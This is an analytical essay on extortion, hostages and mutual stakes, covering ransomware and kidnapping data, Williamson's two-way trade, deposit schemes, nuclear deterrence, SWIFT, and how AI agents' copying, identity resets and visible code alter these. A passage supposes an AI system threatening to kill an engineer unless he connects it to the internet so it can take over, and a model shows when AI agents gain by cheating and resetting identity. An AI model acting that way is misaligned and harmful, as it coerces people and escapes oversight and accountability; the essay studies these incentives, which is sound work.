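*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a case in which Bob has a doctorate instead of money, and Alice's button would annul the degree and erase his memory of it. The essay argues that Alice still couldn't extort him, because he has nothing she wants. It suggests that people who fear extortion could accumulate things useless to a threatener, such as knowledge, but describes this as probably not very practical.

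Bob's lack of money protects him in this example. If he had $1,000 in the bank, Alice could threaten the doctorate and demand the cash. She might also demand his work, since a doctorate usually qualifies a person to do something valuable, or demand money from a relative who would pay to protect his career. An AI agent may be in a similar position. Its notes on a customer's habits could be worthless to other firms, but if its principal would lose the customer without them, someone who threatens the notes can demand money from the principal.

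An extorter can also demand an action instead of money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an AI system that orders an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means. The engineer could be a target even if he had no money, because he can provide the connection. One weakness of this threat is that the system would have no reason to carry it out after taking over. Threats are also less attractive if the target can pretend to comply, which may be easier with a task than with a bank transfer.

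Another defense is to hide what one values. If Alice doesn't know that Bob would be devastated to lose his doctorate, she may threaten something he cares about less, and he can accept a greater risk of losing it.

### Does a rational target simply refuse?

If Alice knew that Bob would never pay, a committed threat would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she wouldn't make it. This is the argument for a policy of never giving in. But the policy protects Bob only if Alice knows about it and believes he will follow it.

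Suppose some people always refuse, the rest always pay, and Alice can't tell them apart. She profits from threatening everyone unless more than two-thirds refuse. Below that level, a refuser faces as many threats as anyone else and loses $10,000 each time. If everyone instead has $100,000 at stake and Alice demands $10,000, threats stop being profitable only when more than 95% refuse. As stakes and demands grow, more people must refuse before refusing protects any of them.

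Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. If he pays one time in four and Alice knows this, she loses $125 per threat on average. But he would have to convince her that he will stick to those odds, and he still risks ruin if she threatens him anyway.

Alice can also commit first. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target is certain to refuse, and so make no threat. It is just as plausible that the target sees that the threatener has committed to going ahead with the threat, and so gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution and leaves open which side benefits from better prediction. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have the advantage. Bob could commit to refusing, knowing that Alice would see it, while he couldn't see any commitment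 she made.

Clifton compares the rush to commit to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who conspicuously throws out the steering wheel forces the other to give way, so both have a reason to do it quickly. If both do it at once, they crash. It can help if the two sides can watch each other, because one may notice the other preparing a dangerous commitment and stop it. But this can also make things worse, because a commitment is useless as a threat unless the other side can see it.

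A commenter on the online post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a boulder because boulders can't be deterred. If targets resist only those who respond to resistance, a threatener has a reason to become unresponsive too. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but calls several common arguments for this view unconvincing and overconfident.

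The best reason to refuse is often that paying invites more threats. If each payment has an even chance of bringing another $1,000 demand, and Bob keeps paying, he should expect to lose $2,000 in total, which raises his threshold from 10% to 20%. If the chance is nine in ten, he should expect to lose $10,000, and paying is never worthwhile. Someone with much more to lose may sensibly pay despite expecting to pay again. If Bob had $100,000 at risk, a nine-in-ten chance of another demand would raise his threshold only to 10%.

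### Evidence from ransomware

Extortion can work even when the threatener has little use for the stake. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, although files that a business needs every day may be of no value to the attackers. Many attackers now also steal data and threaten to publish it.

In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues analysed 382 ransomware attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. They treated the decision to pay and the amount paid as separate steps, and allowed for other differences between victims.

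| Victim's situation | Effect on whether it paid | Effect on the amount, if it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fully recoverable backups | Much less likely to pay | No clear effect |
| Insurance covering ransomware | No clear effect | About 2.8 times as much |
| Attackers stole data | No clear effect | About 4.4 times as much |
| Higher yearly revenue | No clear effect | Paid more |

Backups reduce how much the attackers can destroy. In the wider set of cases, 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 58% of those whose backups turned out to be unusable. Insurance and revenue increase how much a victim can pay, and they affected the size of the ransom rather than whether victims paid. These results roughly fit the distinction between destroyable and payable stakes. The result for stolen data fits less well, because the threat of publication adds to the harm but had no clear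 effect on how many victims paid.

Attackers also seem to consider the victim's finances when setting their demands. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) examined 353 attacks reported to the Dutch police and found that insurance was an important predictor of the initial demand and that revenue may have had an effect. Conti, a criminal group that attacked firms with a median revenue of about €31 million, demanded €6.6 million on average. The average demand from eCh0raix, which attacked much smaller firms, was €750. Their methods also differed, so revenue alone can't explain the gap. Anja Shortland, a political economist interviewed in King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), says that hackers inside a company's network could read its accounts and charge a percentage of its turnover.

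These figures don't cleanly separate the ability to pay from exposure to harm. A company with high revenue has more money, but it also loses more each day it can't operate. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) explains that insurance has the same problem. Firms that depend heavily on computers may be more likely to buy it. Policies also often cover business lost during an outage, which makes it easier to refuse a ransom as well as to pay one. That could be why insured victims paid larger ransoms but did not pay more often. Backups come closest to isolating exposure, since they protect files without giving the firm more cash, but firms with good backups may differ from others in ways the records don't capture.

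In the 2025 analysis, three of the 119 victims that paid never received a key, and at least nine faced further demands. One company without backups paid about €10,000, and the attackers then asked for roughly €1.3 million more. The company refused and spent between €2.5 million and €3.5 million on recovery. Such cases were uncommon, and no victim that paid was infected again within a year. Paying may still have encouraged attacks on other companies, but these records can't show whether it did.

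### Evidence from kidnapping

Kidnapping is a better comparison, because a life is always at stake while the money available varies. Shortland's article *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016) contrasts criminal kidnappings, in which families and firms negotiate, with terrorist kidnappings, in which governments do. Families and firms usually settle for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Governments have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement, and the ransoms they pay can run into millions.

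This suggests that the ability to pay can greatly affect the price even when the threatened harm is similar. It isn't a clean test, though, because terrorists may also want political concessions, and laws against financing terrorism keep the experienced private negotiators out.

Those negotiators work for insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where about 20 competing groups sell kidnap insurance. Much of their work is hiding how much the victim's side can pay. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, reports that employers don't tell their staff about the insurance, and that a relatively poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, preferably handles the talks. The negotiators avoid raising their offer in response to threats of violence, since that would teach the kidnappers to make more threats. They also try to settle at a price that leaves the kidnappers with no profit.

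About 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely, according to Good Authority. In the Niger Delta, pirates for many years released hostages within a week for about $10,000. Insurance therefore hasn't affected kidnapping ransoms the way it seems to have affected ransomware payments, perhaps because kidnappers can't see the policy. Shortland thinks insurers have governed the ransomware market less well, partly because they paid the small early demands without question.

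Kidnapping also shows how one payment can invite later threats. Families and firms that pay generous ransoms often become targets again, and news of a large ransom attracts other criminals. Shortland blames a few unusually large ransoms for the rapid growth of Somali piracy. In *Hijacked*, Dua (2019) counts more than 300 ships held between 2007 and 2012, with ransoms from $200,000 to $10 million.

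The family or employer that overpays bears little of this cost, because most of it falls on future victims and their insurers. So each negotiator is tempted to pay more for a quick release. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) describes how Lloyd's counters this temptation. Its members use standard contracts, follow the same procedure and share information about ransoms. Lloyd's can expel a group that breaks the rules.

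Governments have found it harder to refuse ransoms collectively. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but only the United States and Britain kept to it. Shortland adds that terrorists often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse, to pressure the governments still negotiating. Killing a hostage whose government won't pay can therefore be profitable, because it makes the threat against the next hostage more credible.

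## When both sides have something to lose

A kidnapper risks little in talks with a victim's family, but trading partners can usually hurt each other by ending the trade. Williamson thought that firms could use this to make their promises believable without one of them posting a deposit. Each firm buys something from the other and builds equipment that is useful mainly for that trade.

### Williamson's two-way trade

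In his example, a seller has already built special equipment, and finishing each unit costs it another 1. The contract price is 2. Depending on demand when the unit is due, it may be worth 4 to the buyer, slightly less than 2 (1.9 in the table), or nothing.

| What the unit is worth to the buyer | Buyer's gain if it takes the unit | Seller's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
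| 1.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The two firms jointly gain from finishing the unit whether it is worth 4 or 1.9. But a buyer that considers only its own profit will take it only when it is worth 4. At 1.9, the buyer cancels to save 0.1, and the seller loses a profit of 1.

Now suppose the firms also trade in the other direction on the same terms, and both understand that either both orders go ahead or neither does. Each firm then gains once as a buyer and once as a seller, so its profit equals the combined gain in the last column. Both want to continue when demand is 4 or 1.9 and stop when it is 0. If the three levels are equally likely, the average gain per unit rises from 1 to 1.3, before subtracting the cost of the equipment.

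Two-way trade can work as well as the best cash deposit. In Williamson's earlier model, where a unit's value could be anything from 0 to 1, a deposit equal to the cost of the special equipment gave the buyer an expected gain of 0.145. If two firms with the same costs each buy from the other, each has the same expected gain, (1 − 0.3)²/2 − 0.1 = 0.145.

The hostages in this arrangement are the two sets of equipment. Each firm always keeps its own, but the equipment is worth much less if the trade ends. Neither firm can profit from contriving a breach, because it would have nothing to seize and its own equipment would lose value too. Either firm could still threaten to leave unless it gets a better price, but leaving would cost both firms about the same.

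### Why the two orders must depend on each other

Williamson assumes that the firms treat the two orders as one. If they didn't, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma when demand was 1.9 on both sides. A firm that refused its partner's unit but still sold its own would gain 1, which is more than the 0.9 it gets by trading both ways. Its partner would lose 0.1. If both refused, both would get nothing. Each firm therefore does better by refusing, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer trading to both refusing.

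Linking the orders removes the temptation, and in this case the link is easy to enforce because a firm whose partner has refused saves 0.1 by refusing as well. But suppose demand is 4 for one firm and 1.9 for the other. If the firm with weak demand refuses to buy, its partner would give up a gain of 2 by refusing in return, so the partner might not retaliate unless it cared about later orders. Williamson's argument works best when demand in the two firms' markets rises and falls together, as he assumes.

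### Oil companies that supplied their rivals

Williamson applied the model to a puzzling practice among oil companies. Under a 1963 agreement, Imperial Oil supplied Shell with petroleum products in Canada's Maritime provinces, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. Large refineries are much cheaper to run per barrel than small ones, so it made sense for rivals to share them. But they could have done so through ordinary one-way sales, which would have saved just as much on transport.

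Williamson argues that each company built more capacity than its own customers needed and would have been stuck with the excess if the other had stopped buying. Company documents collected by Canadian competition investigators mention an "entry fee", meaning investment in refineries or distribution. Firms that had not invested enough got worse terms or no supplies. Shell argued that it had met this requirement because its investment in Montreal meant it had "by exchange invested in the Maritimes".

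The investigators concluded in 1981 that these arrangements restricted competition. Williamson thought the fee could be a hostage, but accepted that the same exchange might both lower costs and keep out competitors. The documents can't settle whether the fee was a hostage, because companies that wanted to exclude newcomers would also have demanded an entry fee.

### Deposits in a Prisoner's Dilemma

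Parties that have no special equipment can create a similar stake with deposits, a method that Keren and Raub studied for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Clifton gives a version of the game in which each player receives these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | −1 | −3 |
| You defect | 0 | −2 |

Defecting gains you 1 in either column. Now suppose each player gives a deposit to a neutral third party and loses it by defecting. With a deposit of 1.5, defecting gives you −1.5 if the other player cooperates and −3.5 if they defect. Cooperating gives you −1 or −3, so it is better in both cases. Any deposit above 1 has the same effect.

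The two temptations are equal in this game, but they can differ in others. Clifton calls the gain from defecting against a cooperator "greed" and the gain from defecting against a defector "fear". A deposit must exceed both to make cooperation your best choice whatever the other player does. If your payoff from being betrayed were −5 instead of −3, fear would be 3. A deposit of 2 would then make cooperation worthwhile only if you expected the other player to cooperate, and two suspicious players could still both defect.

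Both players also have to post a deposit. If you alone post 1.5, you will cooperate even when you know the other player will defect, because −3 is better than −3.5. You then get −3 and they get 0. The decision to post therefore has the same payoffs as the original game, and each player would like the other to post alone. An escrow service can make it safe to offer a deposit by returning it unless both players have posted.

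The deposit can also be too large if the injured player receives it when it is forfeited. Betrayal lowers a cooperator's payoff by 2, from −1 to −3, so a player who would collect more than 2 would prefer to be betrayed and might try to provoke it. The deposit should therefore be between 1 and 2 when the recipient values it as much as its owner does. These limits follow from Clifton's payoffs, though Clifton doesn't add deposits to the game.

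### Counterthreats

A counterthreat gives a threatener something to lose. In the earlier example, Alice has a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000. If Bob is certain to press his button whenever Alice presses hers, pressing hers effectively costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000.

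| | Bob has no button | Bob has a button |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss if she carries out the threat | $500 | $2,500 |
| Bob's loss if she carries it out | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Total loss | $10,500 | $13,500 |
| Alice gains on average if the chance of payment is above | 33% | 71% |
| Bob should pay if he thinks the risk is above | 10% | 9% |

Alice now needs to be much more confident that Bob will pay. Bob has slightly more reason to pay, because refusing could do him more harm. The counterthreat therefore protects him only by discouraging Alice from making the threat. If an attack does happen, the total damage is nearly 30% greater, so the counterthreat reduces the expected damage only if it prevents more than about 22% of attacks.

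Bob's threat has the same credibility problem as Alice's. Once she has destroyed his money, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 and recovers nothing. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance he will press it, she needs a 60% chance of payment instead of 71%. The essay suggests that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, and that the risk of prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. It also suggests that making sure future agents have enough to lose could discourage them from making threats. But it warns that preparing a counterthreat can look just like preparing an attack, and that using one can escalate a conflict.

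Williamson's oil companies don't have this problem. Their spare capacity loses value as soon as trade stops, without anyone deciding to destroy it.

### Larger losses and larger demands

When two sides could badly hurt each other, the large losses they both face leave room for very unequal deals. Clifton describes an example by Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, they are equally likely to win a war, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60. If the damage to each were 40, they could expect only 10 from fighting, and both would prefer any division that gives each side between 10 and 90. A country that could commit itself first might demand nearly 90.

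Having more to lose can still prevent wars that start from overconfidence. Clifton reports James Fearon's view that rational parties may fight because they have different private information about who would win, and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war over it. If each would lose 10 by fighting, each expects to gain 60 from war, and no division of the 100 can give both of them that much. If each would lose 40, each expects to gain only 30, so a peaceful deal is possible. Mutual exposure can therefore make war less likely while making extortion more profitable.

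Fearon also lists two other causes of war: disputes over things that can't be divided, and the inability to trust the other side to keep a settlement. Two countries could settle an indivisible dispute by letting a simulation they both trust decide the winner, which would spare them the damage of fighting. But the loser would still have to honour the result, which it might do partly to avoid the damage of a real war.

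### Nuclear deterrence and false alarms

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack can't save its people by retaliating, so nuclear powers have tried to make retaliation believable by building weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. This left both populations exposed, so neither government could expect to attack safely.

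No country has used nuclear weapons against another nuclear power. This fits deterrence theory, but there have been few nuclear powers and they had other reasons to avoid war, so it is hard to tell how much deterrence contributed. It hasn't prevented all fighting, since India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. An attacker may doubt that its rival would respond to a small attack by doing enormous harm.

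False alarms are more dangerous when retaliation is quick. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Had his superiors believed the report, the Soviet Union's readiness to retaliate, which was meant to prevent a war, could have led to one.

The game with deposits shows roughly how much error an arrangement can tolerate. Suppose an arbitrator catches 90% of defectors but also wrongly punishes 10% of cooperators, and nobody receives the forfeited deposits. As with the parts seller's deposit, mistakes put both a lower and an upper limit on the size of the deposit, here 1.25 and 10. If the arbitrator wrongly punishes 40% of cooperators, only deposits between 2 and 2.5 work, and at 45% no deposit works. In general, for any deposit to work, the arbitrator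 must be more than twice as likely to punish a defector as a cooperator.

Two-sided deposits can reduce the harm from such mistakes. If each player's forfeited deposit goes to the other, honest players gain from mistakes as often as they lose, and the upper limit of 10 no longer applies, though the limit of 2 on what an injured player should receive still does. Mistaken forfeitures, unlike mistaken nuclear strikes, are also reversible, because an arbitrator can order a refund.

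### When one side has less to lose

Trading partners often depend on each other unequally. In Williamson's model, demand ranges from 0 to 1. If one firm has special equipment with running costs of 0.3 and the other has general-purpose equipment with running costs of 0.7, the first wants to continue whenever demand is above 0.3, but the second wants to stop whenever it is below 0.7, so they disagree 40% of the time. Equal investment would solve this, although Williamson notes that it isn't essential. The firms would also agree if the goods were always worth 0.4 more to the one with general-purpose equipment.

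Japanese carmakers seem to have used hostages to reassure suppliers that depended heavily on them. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006), in *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, found that carmakers owned shares in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to them. When a carmaker owned no shares in its suppliers, it bought more from those that had committed more of their capacity to it. Ahmadjian and Oxley argue that a hostage is stronger if it is valuable, lasting and easy for others to observe. By this standard, shareholdings are the stronger hostage because they are public and hard to sell in Japan. Larger orders may be enough when the supplier has less to fear.

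In *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry*, Ahmadjian and Oxley used the recession of 1992 to 1995 to test whether these hostages changed how carmakers behaved. They studied records for 132 listed suppliers and 11 carmakers, and allowed for lasting differences between suppliers and for changes in the carmakers' own sales.

| | Carmaker owns no shares in the supplier | Carmaker owns shares |
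|---|---|---|
| Fall in the supplier's sales during the recession | About 2.9% | About 1.2% |
| Fall in the supplier's return on assets | Almost 1 percentage point | About a tenth as much |
| Rise in the supplier's sales when the carmaker's sales rise by 10% | About 1.5% | About 2.4% |

The first two rows support the hostage model, because carmakers protected the suppliers in which they owned shares. The last row contradicts Ahmadjian and Oxley's prediction from the model that these suppliers would have steadier sales in ordinary times. Instead, they adjusted more to the carmaker's needs. Their profits depended less on their sales, however, which suggests that carmakers compensated them in other ways. In interviews, executives described giving technical help, adjusting prices and asking banks for easier loan terms. The hostage may therefore have supported a promise to look after the supplier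 in bad times rather than a promise of steady orders.

The shares were probably too small to explain this. For 10 of the 11 carmakers, the typical holding was less than 10% of the supplier. Ahmadjian and Oxley think the carmaker's reputation was also at stake, since published directories listed these holdings and other firms would notice if a carmaker abandoned a supplier. They admit that examples of broken commitments are hard to find, so it is uncertain how much a carmaker's reputation would suffer.

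Unequal dependence may also affect how firms share the profits. *The effect of Keiretsu affiliation and resource dependencies on supplier firm performance* (2006) examined all 470 companies that supplied parts directly to Japanese carmakers. Suppliers performed better when they depended less on the carmaker and when the carmaker depended more on them. Bargaining theory would predict this, but better suppliers may also find it easier to attract other customers and make themselves hard to replace.

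### When dependence changes

A balanced arrangement can become lopsided. Shell's sales in the Maritimes grew quickly, and Imperial became unhappy about helping a rival expand. If Shell grew large enough to justify its own refinery there, it would lose much less by ending the exchange. Imperial renewed the agreement only after adding a price penalty for unusually fast growth and restricting Shell's purchases from other suppliers. Williamson thought such terms could keep both companies committed, but he recognised that they could also help rivals divide up a market.

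Dependence can also grow without anyone planning it. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe how this happened with SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, the bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Its competitors worried about depending on that system, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave, and the banks came to depend on a network that governments could control.

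### When an outsider can break the relationship

Political scientists in the liberal tradition, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, have argued that coercion is less effective between countries whose economies depend on each other. Nye applied this to cyberattacks, which a country may avoid if the damage would spread to its own economy. Farrell and Newman reply that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new members prefer to connect where many others already have. A country with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, the chokepoint effect.

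Iran experienced the second in 2012, when the European Union, partly because of American pressure, banned SWIFT from serving targeted Iranian banks. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions had been using the network. They were a tiny part of SWIFT's business, but losing access shut Iran's major banks, including its central bank, out of the international payment system. Ending the ban became one of Iran's main aims in talks over its nuclear programme, and the eventual agreement included it.

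The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened new sanctions. SWIFT again cut off important Iranian institutions, although the European Union objected. European companies and Iran both had reasons to keep trading, but a third country could stop them. Two parties can therefore have well-matched stakes in their relationship and still be vulnerable if both rely on something an outsider controls.

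Using a chokepoint can also weaken it, because other countries may build alternatives. After the American threats, Germany's foreign minister called for European payment channels that would be less exposed to the United States. The country that controls a chokepoint therefore has a long-term stake in restraint, though this didn't prevent the sanctions on Iran. Laws and policy can restrain it too. Farrell and Newman find that the United States used its internet companies for surveillance but rarely to cut off other countries, partly because it had committed itself to an open internet.

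Few countries control a true chokepoint, which Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) requires a near monopoly. The dollar is involved in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, the American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. The United States and China can therefore each cut off something the other needs. This is closer to a pair of counterthreats than to Williamson's two-way trade, because each government would have to choose to do the damage, and each could build up other sources of supply in the meantime.

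Counterthreats don't work against an outsider who has nothing to lose. If Alice owned only the $500 that her button costs to press, Bob's button would have nothing left to destroy, and she would again need only a one-in-three chance of payment. Mutual stakes can also increase the losses such an outsider can threaten. When demand is high in Williamson's example, two-way trade is worth 3 to each firm, so anyone who can interrupt it can threaten a total loss of 6.

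*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets can protect one another by promising to retaliate together. If Alice threatened one of ten people who each had $1,000, she could gain less than from Bob, who has more money, but all ten might punish her. This protection works only if Alice has something they can take away.

### Conditions for cooperation

The models prove some of the conditions under which mutual stakes support cooperation, while others are inferences from particular cases.

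| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| Both sides want to continue in the same circumstances | Proved in Williamson's model if both invest equally, demand moves together and neither order goes ahead alone |
| Each side would lose more by defecting than it could gain | Proved for the Prisoner's Dilemma with deposits, if both sides post them |
| Neither side would profit from the other's breach | Proved for deposits that compensate the injured player, if they are below 2 in the example |
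| Punishment falls on defectors much more often than on cooperators | Proved for the same game when nobody receives forfeited deposits; the danger of irreversible punishment is inferred from nuclear false alarms |
| The loss happens automatically, or retaliation is believable | The need for believable retaliation is proved in the one-shot threat game; the advantage of automatic loss in practice is inferred from the oil exchanges |
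| Neither side can easily reduce its own dependence | Inferred from the oil exchanges |
| No outsider controls something that both sides need | Inferred from Farrell and Newman's account of SWIFT |

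## What changes when the holder is an AI system

An AI system might be able to copy itself, change its identity, and reveal its inner workings to prove that it will keep a promise. People and firms find it hard to change identity, and they can't copy themselves or prove a promise in this way. An AI system can also divide itself into several agents. Each ability changes what the system can pledge and what others can threaten. Economists have modelled the effect of changing identity, and game theorists have modelled the effect of visible code. Conclusions about copying and dividing are mostly inferences from these older models.

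### Copies and backups

Suppose the parts seller's agent has spent a year learning its customers' habits, and losing that knowledge would cost the firm $10,000. Anyone able to delete the agent could demand up to that amount. If the firm made a backup last night, deletion would cost it perhaps $200, which covers a day's lost learning and the work of restoring a file. The firm would then refuse a demand for $1,000. This fits the Dutch ransomware records, in which victims with fully recoverable backups rarely paid.

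The backup also makes the agent useless as a hostage. A seller that could gain $9,000 by cheating might offer to let the buyer delete the seller's agent after a broken promise, but with a backup the seller risks only $200. Copying weakens hostages and extortion equally if everyone knows about the copies.

Secret copies weaken hostages more than they weaken threats. Suppose six in ten agents have a backup and outsiders can't tell which. A buyer that would lose as much from a cheating seller as it would gain from an honest one will avoid all of these agents, because most can cheat safely. An honest agent can't easily reassure the buyer, since it can show that a backup exists but can't prove that none does. Alice, however, needed only a one-in-three chance of payment, so she can still profit from threats if the four in ten agents without backups pay.

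An agent can still lose anything that copying doesn't duplicate. A thousand copies share one bank balance and one allotment of rented processors. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest punishing AI agents by restricting their access to communication networks, making them pay for computing resources, or revoking a registration they need to trade. These stakes work as hostages because a bank, cloud provider or registrar records who holds what. But they also expose the agent to extortion, especially by someone who controls that record.

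Backups only partly protect exclusive data. A backup keeps the seller's firm from losing its customer list, but it doesn't stop a thief from publishing the list, which is valuable because competitors don't have it. Each extra copy is also another file to steal, so making backups can increase the danger of a leak.

Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents without a known owner to ships. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that courts could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison works better for capital because seized capital, like an arrested ship, can't be used elsewhere while the court holds it, whereas an arrested program may have a copy running elsewhere.

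### Reputation without a lasting identity

An AI agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by dropping the name it is attached to. Leibo and colleagues say that agents lack "identity friction", the difficulty people have in changing their bodies and relationships to escape punishment. An agent caught cheating could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start a new one to avoid the old one's debts.

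*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation alone will keep such an agent honest. The agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The reputation level F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much evidence supports them. An agent with perfect ratings from only three customers has a high F and a low M. F and M together determine v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so the agent needs both good ratings and a long record to attract much business.

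In each period, the agent chooses between two courses:

- If it serves its customers honestly, it earns a fee f on each dollar of business. It also chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings.
- If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the business once. It then pays a reset cost κᴿ and starts again with a poor reputation.

The market can also demand a stake from the agent of κˢ for each dollar of business, and the agent loses this stake if it cheats. An honest agent keeps the stake but gives up *a* dollars per period for each dollar staked, because it could have used the money elsewhere. The agent values a dollar in the next period at β dollars today, and β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

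The full problem needs a computer, but it becomes simple when reputations change so slowly that the changes can be ignored. If honesty is the better choice for a newcomer, an established agent will stay honest when

(f − aκˢ)v / (1 − β) ≥ (θ − κˢ)v − κᴿ + β(f − aκˢ)v₀ / (1 − β),

where v₀ is the business that a new identity attracts. The left side is the value of earning fees under the old name forever. The right side is the stolen money, less the stake and the reset cost, plus the fees earned later under a new name.

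Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and a reset cost of 0.05, and a new identity starts with F and M both at 0.01. To put this in dollars, suppose an agent with a perfect reputation handles $100,000 of business per period. Starting again then costs $5,000, and a new identity attracts $1,000 of business. With β = 0.9, one of the values they use, and no stake, the condition gives these results:

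| Business the agent handles | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,540 | Honesty |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 | Equal |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 | Cheating |

Suppose each dollar of business is worth 60 cents in present and future fees to an honest agent, and 70 cents to one that steals. An agent with a better reputation has more future income to lose, but customers also trust it with more money, so its gain from stealing grows faster than its loss. The cost of starting again is enough to keep smaller agents honest, but the agent with the best reputation gains more than that by cheating, so it cheats.

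Small changes can reverse this result. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20 for each dollar of business, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable and cheating is never profitable. The reset cost also affects which agents cheat. If new identities are free, every agent cheats, including newcomers. If starting again costs $10,000, only agents handling more than $94,600 cheat, and a cost above about $10,540 deters them all.

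These figures assume that a new identity never grows, so they understate how tempting it is for an established agent to start again where reputations recover quickly. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full problem by computer. The simple rule matched the full solution closely when new ratings had a weight of 0.001 in the agent's reputation, but less closely as the weight rose to 0.1 and 0.2. In the full problem, cheating was generally worthwhile for a smaller range of reputations when the market required larger stakes or when β was higher.

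Cheating was also generally less attractive when the agent had to take a new identity than when it kept its old one with a worse rating. An agent that takes a new identity loses its long record, which would have brought in business again once its ratings improved.

If an agent can rebuild its reputation for $3,000, nobody can extort more than that by threatening to ruin it with a false complaint, but fear for its reputation won't stop it from stealing $5,000 either. Cheap identities therefore weaken both reputation as a hostage and extortion through false complaints. They also help extorters, who can change names to avoid retaliation.

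Leibo and colleagues describe a system in which new agents inherit a shared reputation from their creators. This would make punishment harder to escape, but it would also give an extortionist more to threaten, because one false complaint could hurt every agent that shares the reputation.

### When stakes burden honest agents

A stake can make up for a weak reputation. In the example with β = 0.9, suppose an honest agent gives up 3 cents per period for each dollar staked. A stake of about 8% of its business is then enough to keep an agent of any size from cheating, which is $8,000 for the largest agent. An agent that considers only the current period would need a stake of about $61,000. An agent that expects to keep its name for a long time can therefore post a much smaller stake.

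The $8,000 stake costs an honest agent $240 per period, or 4% of its fees. It costs more when the agent has better uses for the money. Suppose β is 0.975 and each dollar staked costs the agent 5 cents per period. Locking up $100 forever then costs an honest agent the equivalent of $200 today, while an agent that cheats loses $100 once. So for an agent with a lot of business, a larger stake makes cheating more tempting.

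Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the simple case, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a is less than the fee f. They suggest that larger stakes could be counterproductive when a is f or more, but leave the question open. They also find that stakes lead honest agents to spend less on quality, because each customer becomes less profitable. Markets can reduce these effects by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

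### Programs that read each other

AI agents may be able to make believable promises without a stake, by showing each other the code that controls them. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

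The simplest example is CliqueBot, which Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. In Clifton's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two CliqueBots get −1 each. A player who submits a program that behaves differently faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither player has a reason to switch. The players can cooperate in a single meeting without a deposit or a court.

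CliqueBot, however, will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment in the code, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains. Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. Two DupocBots will find such proofs and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other that depends on its own behavior.

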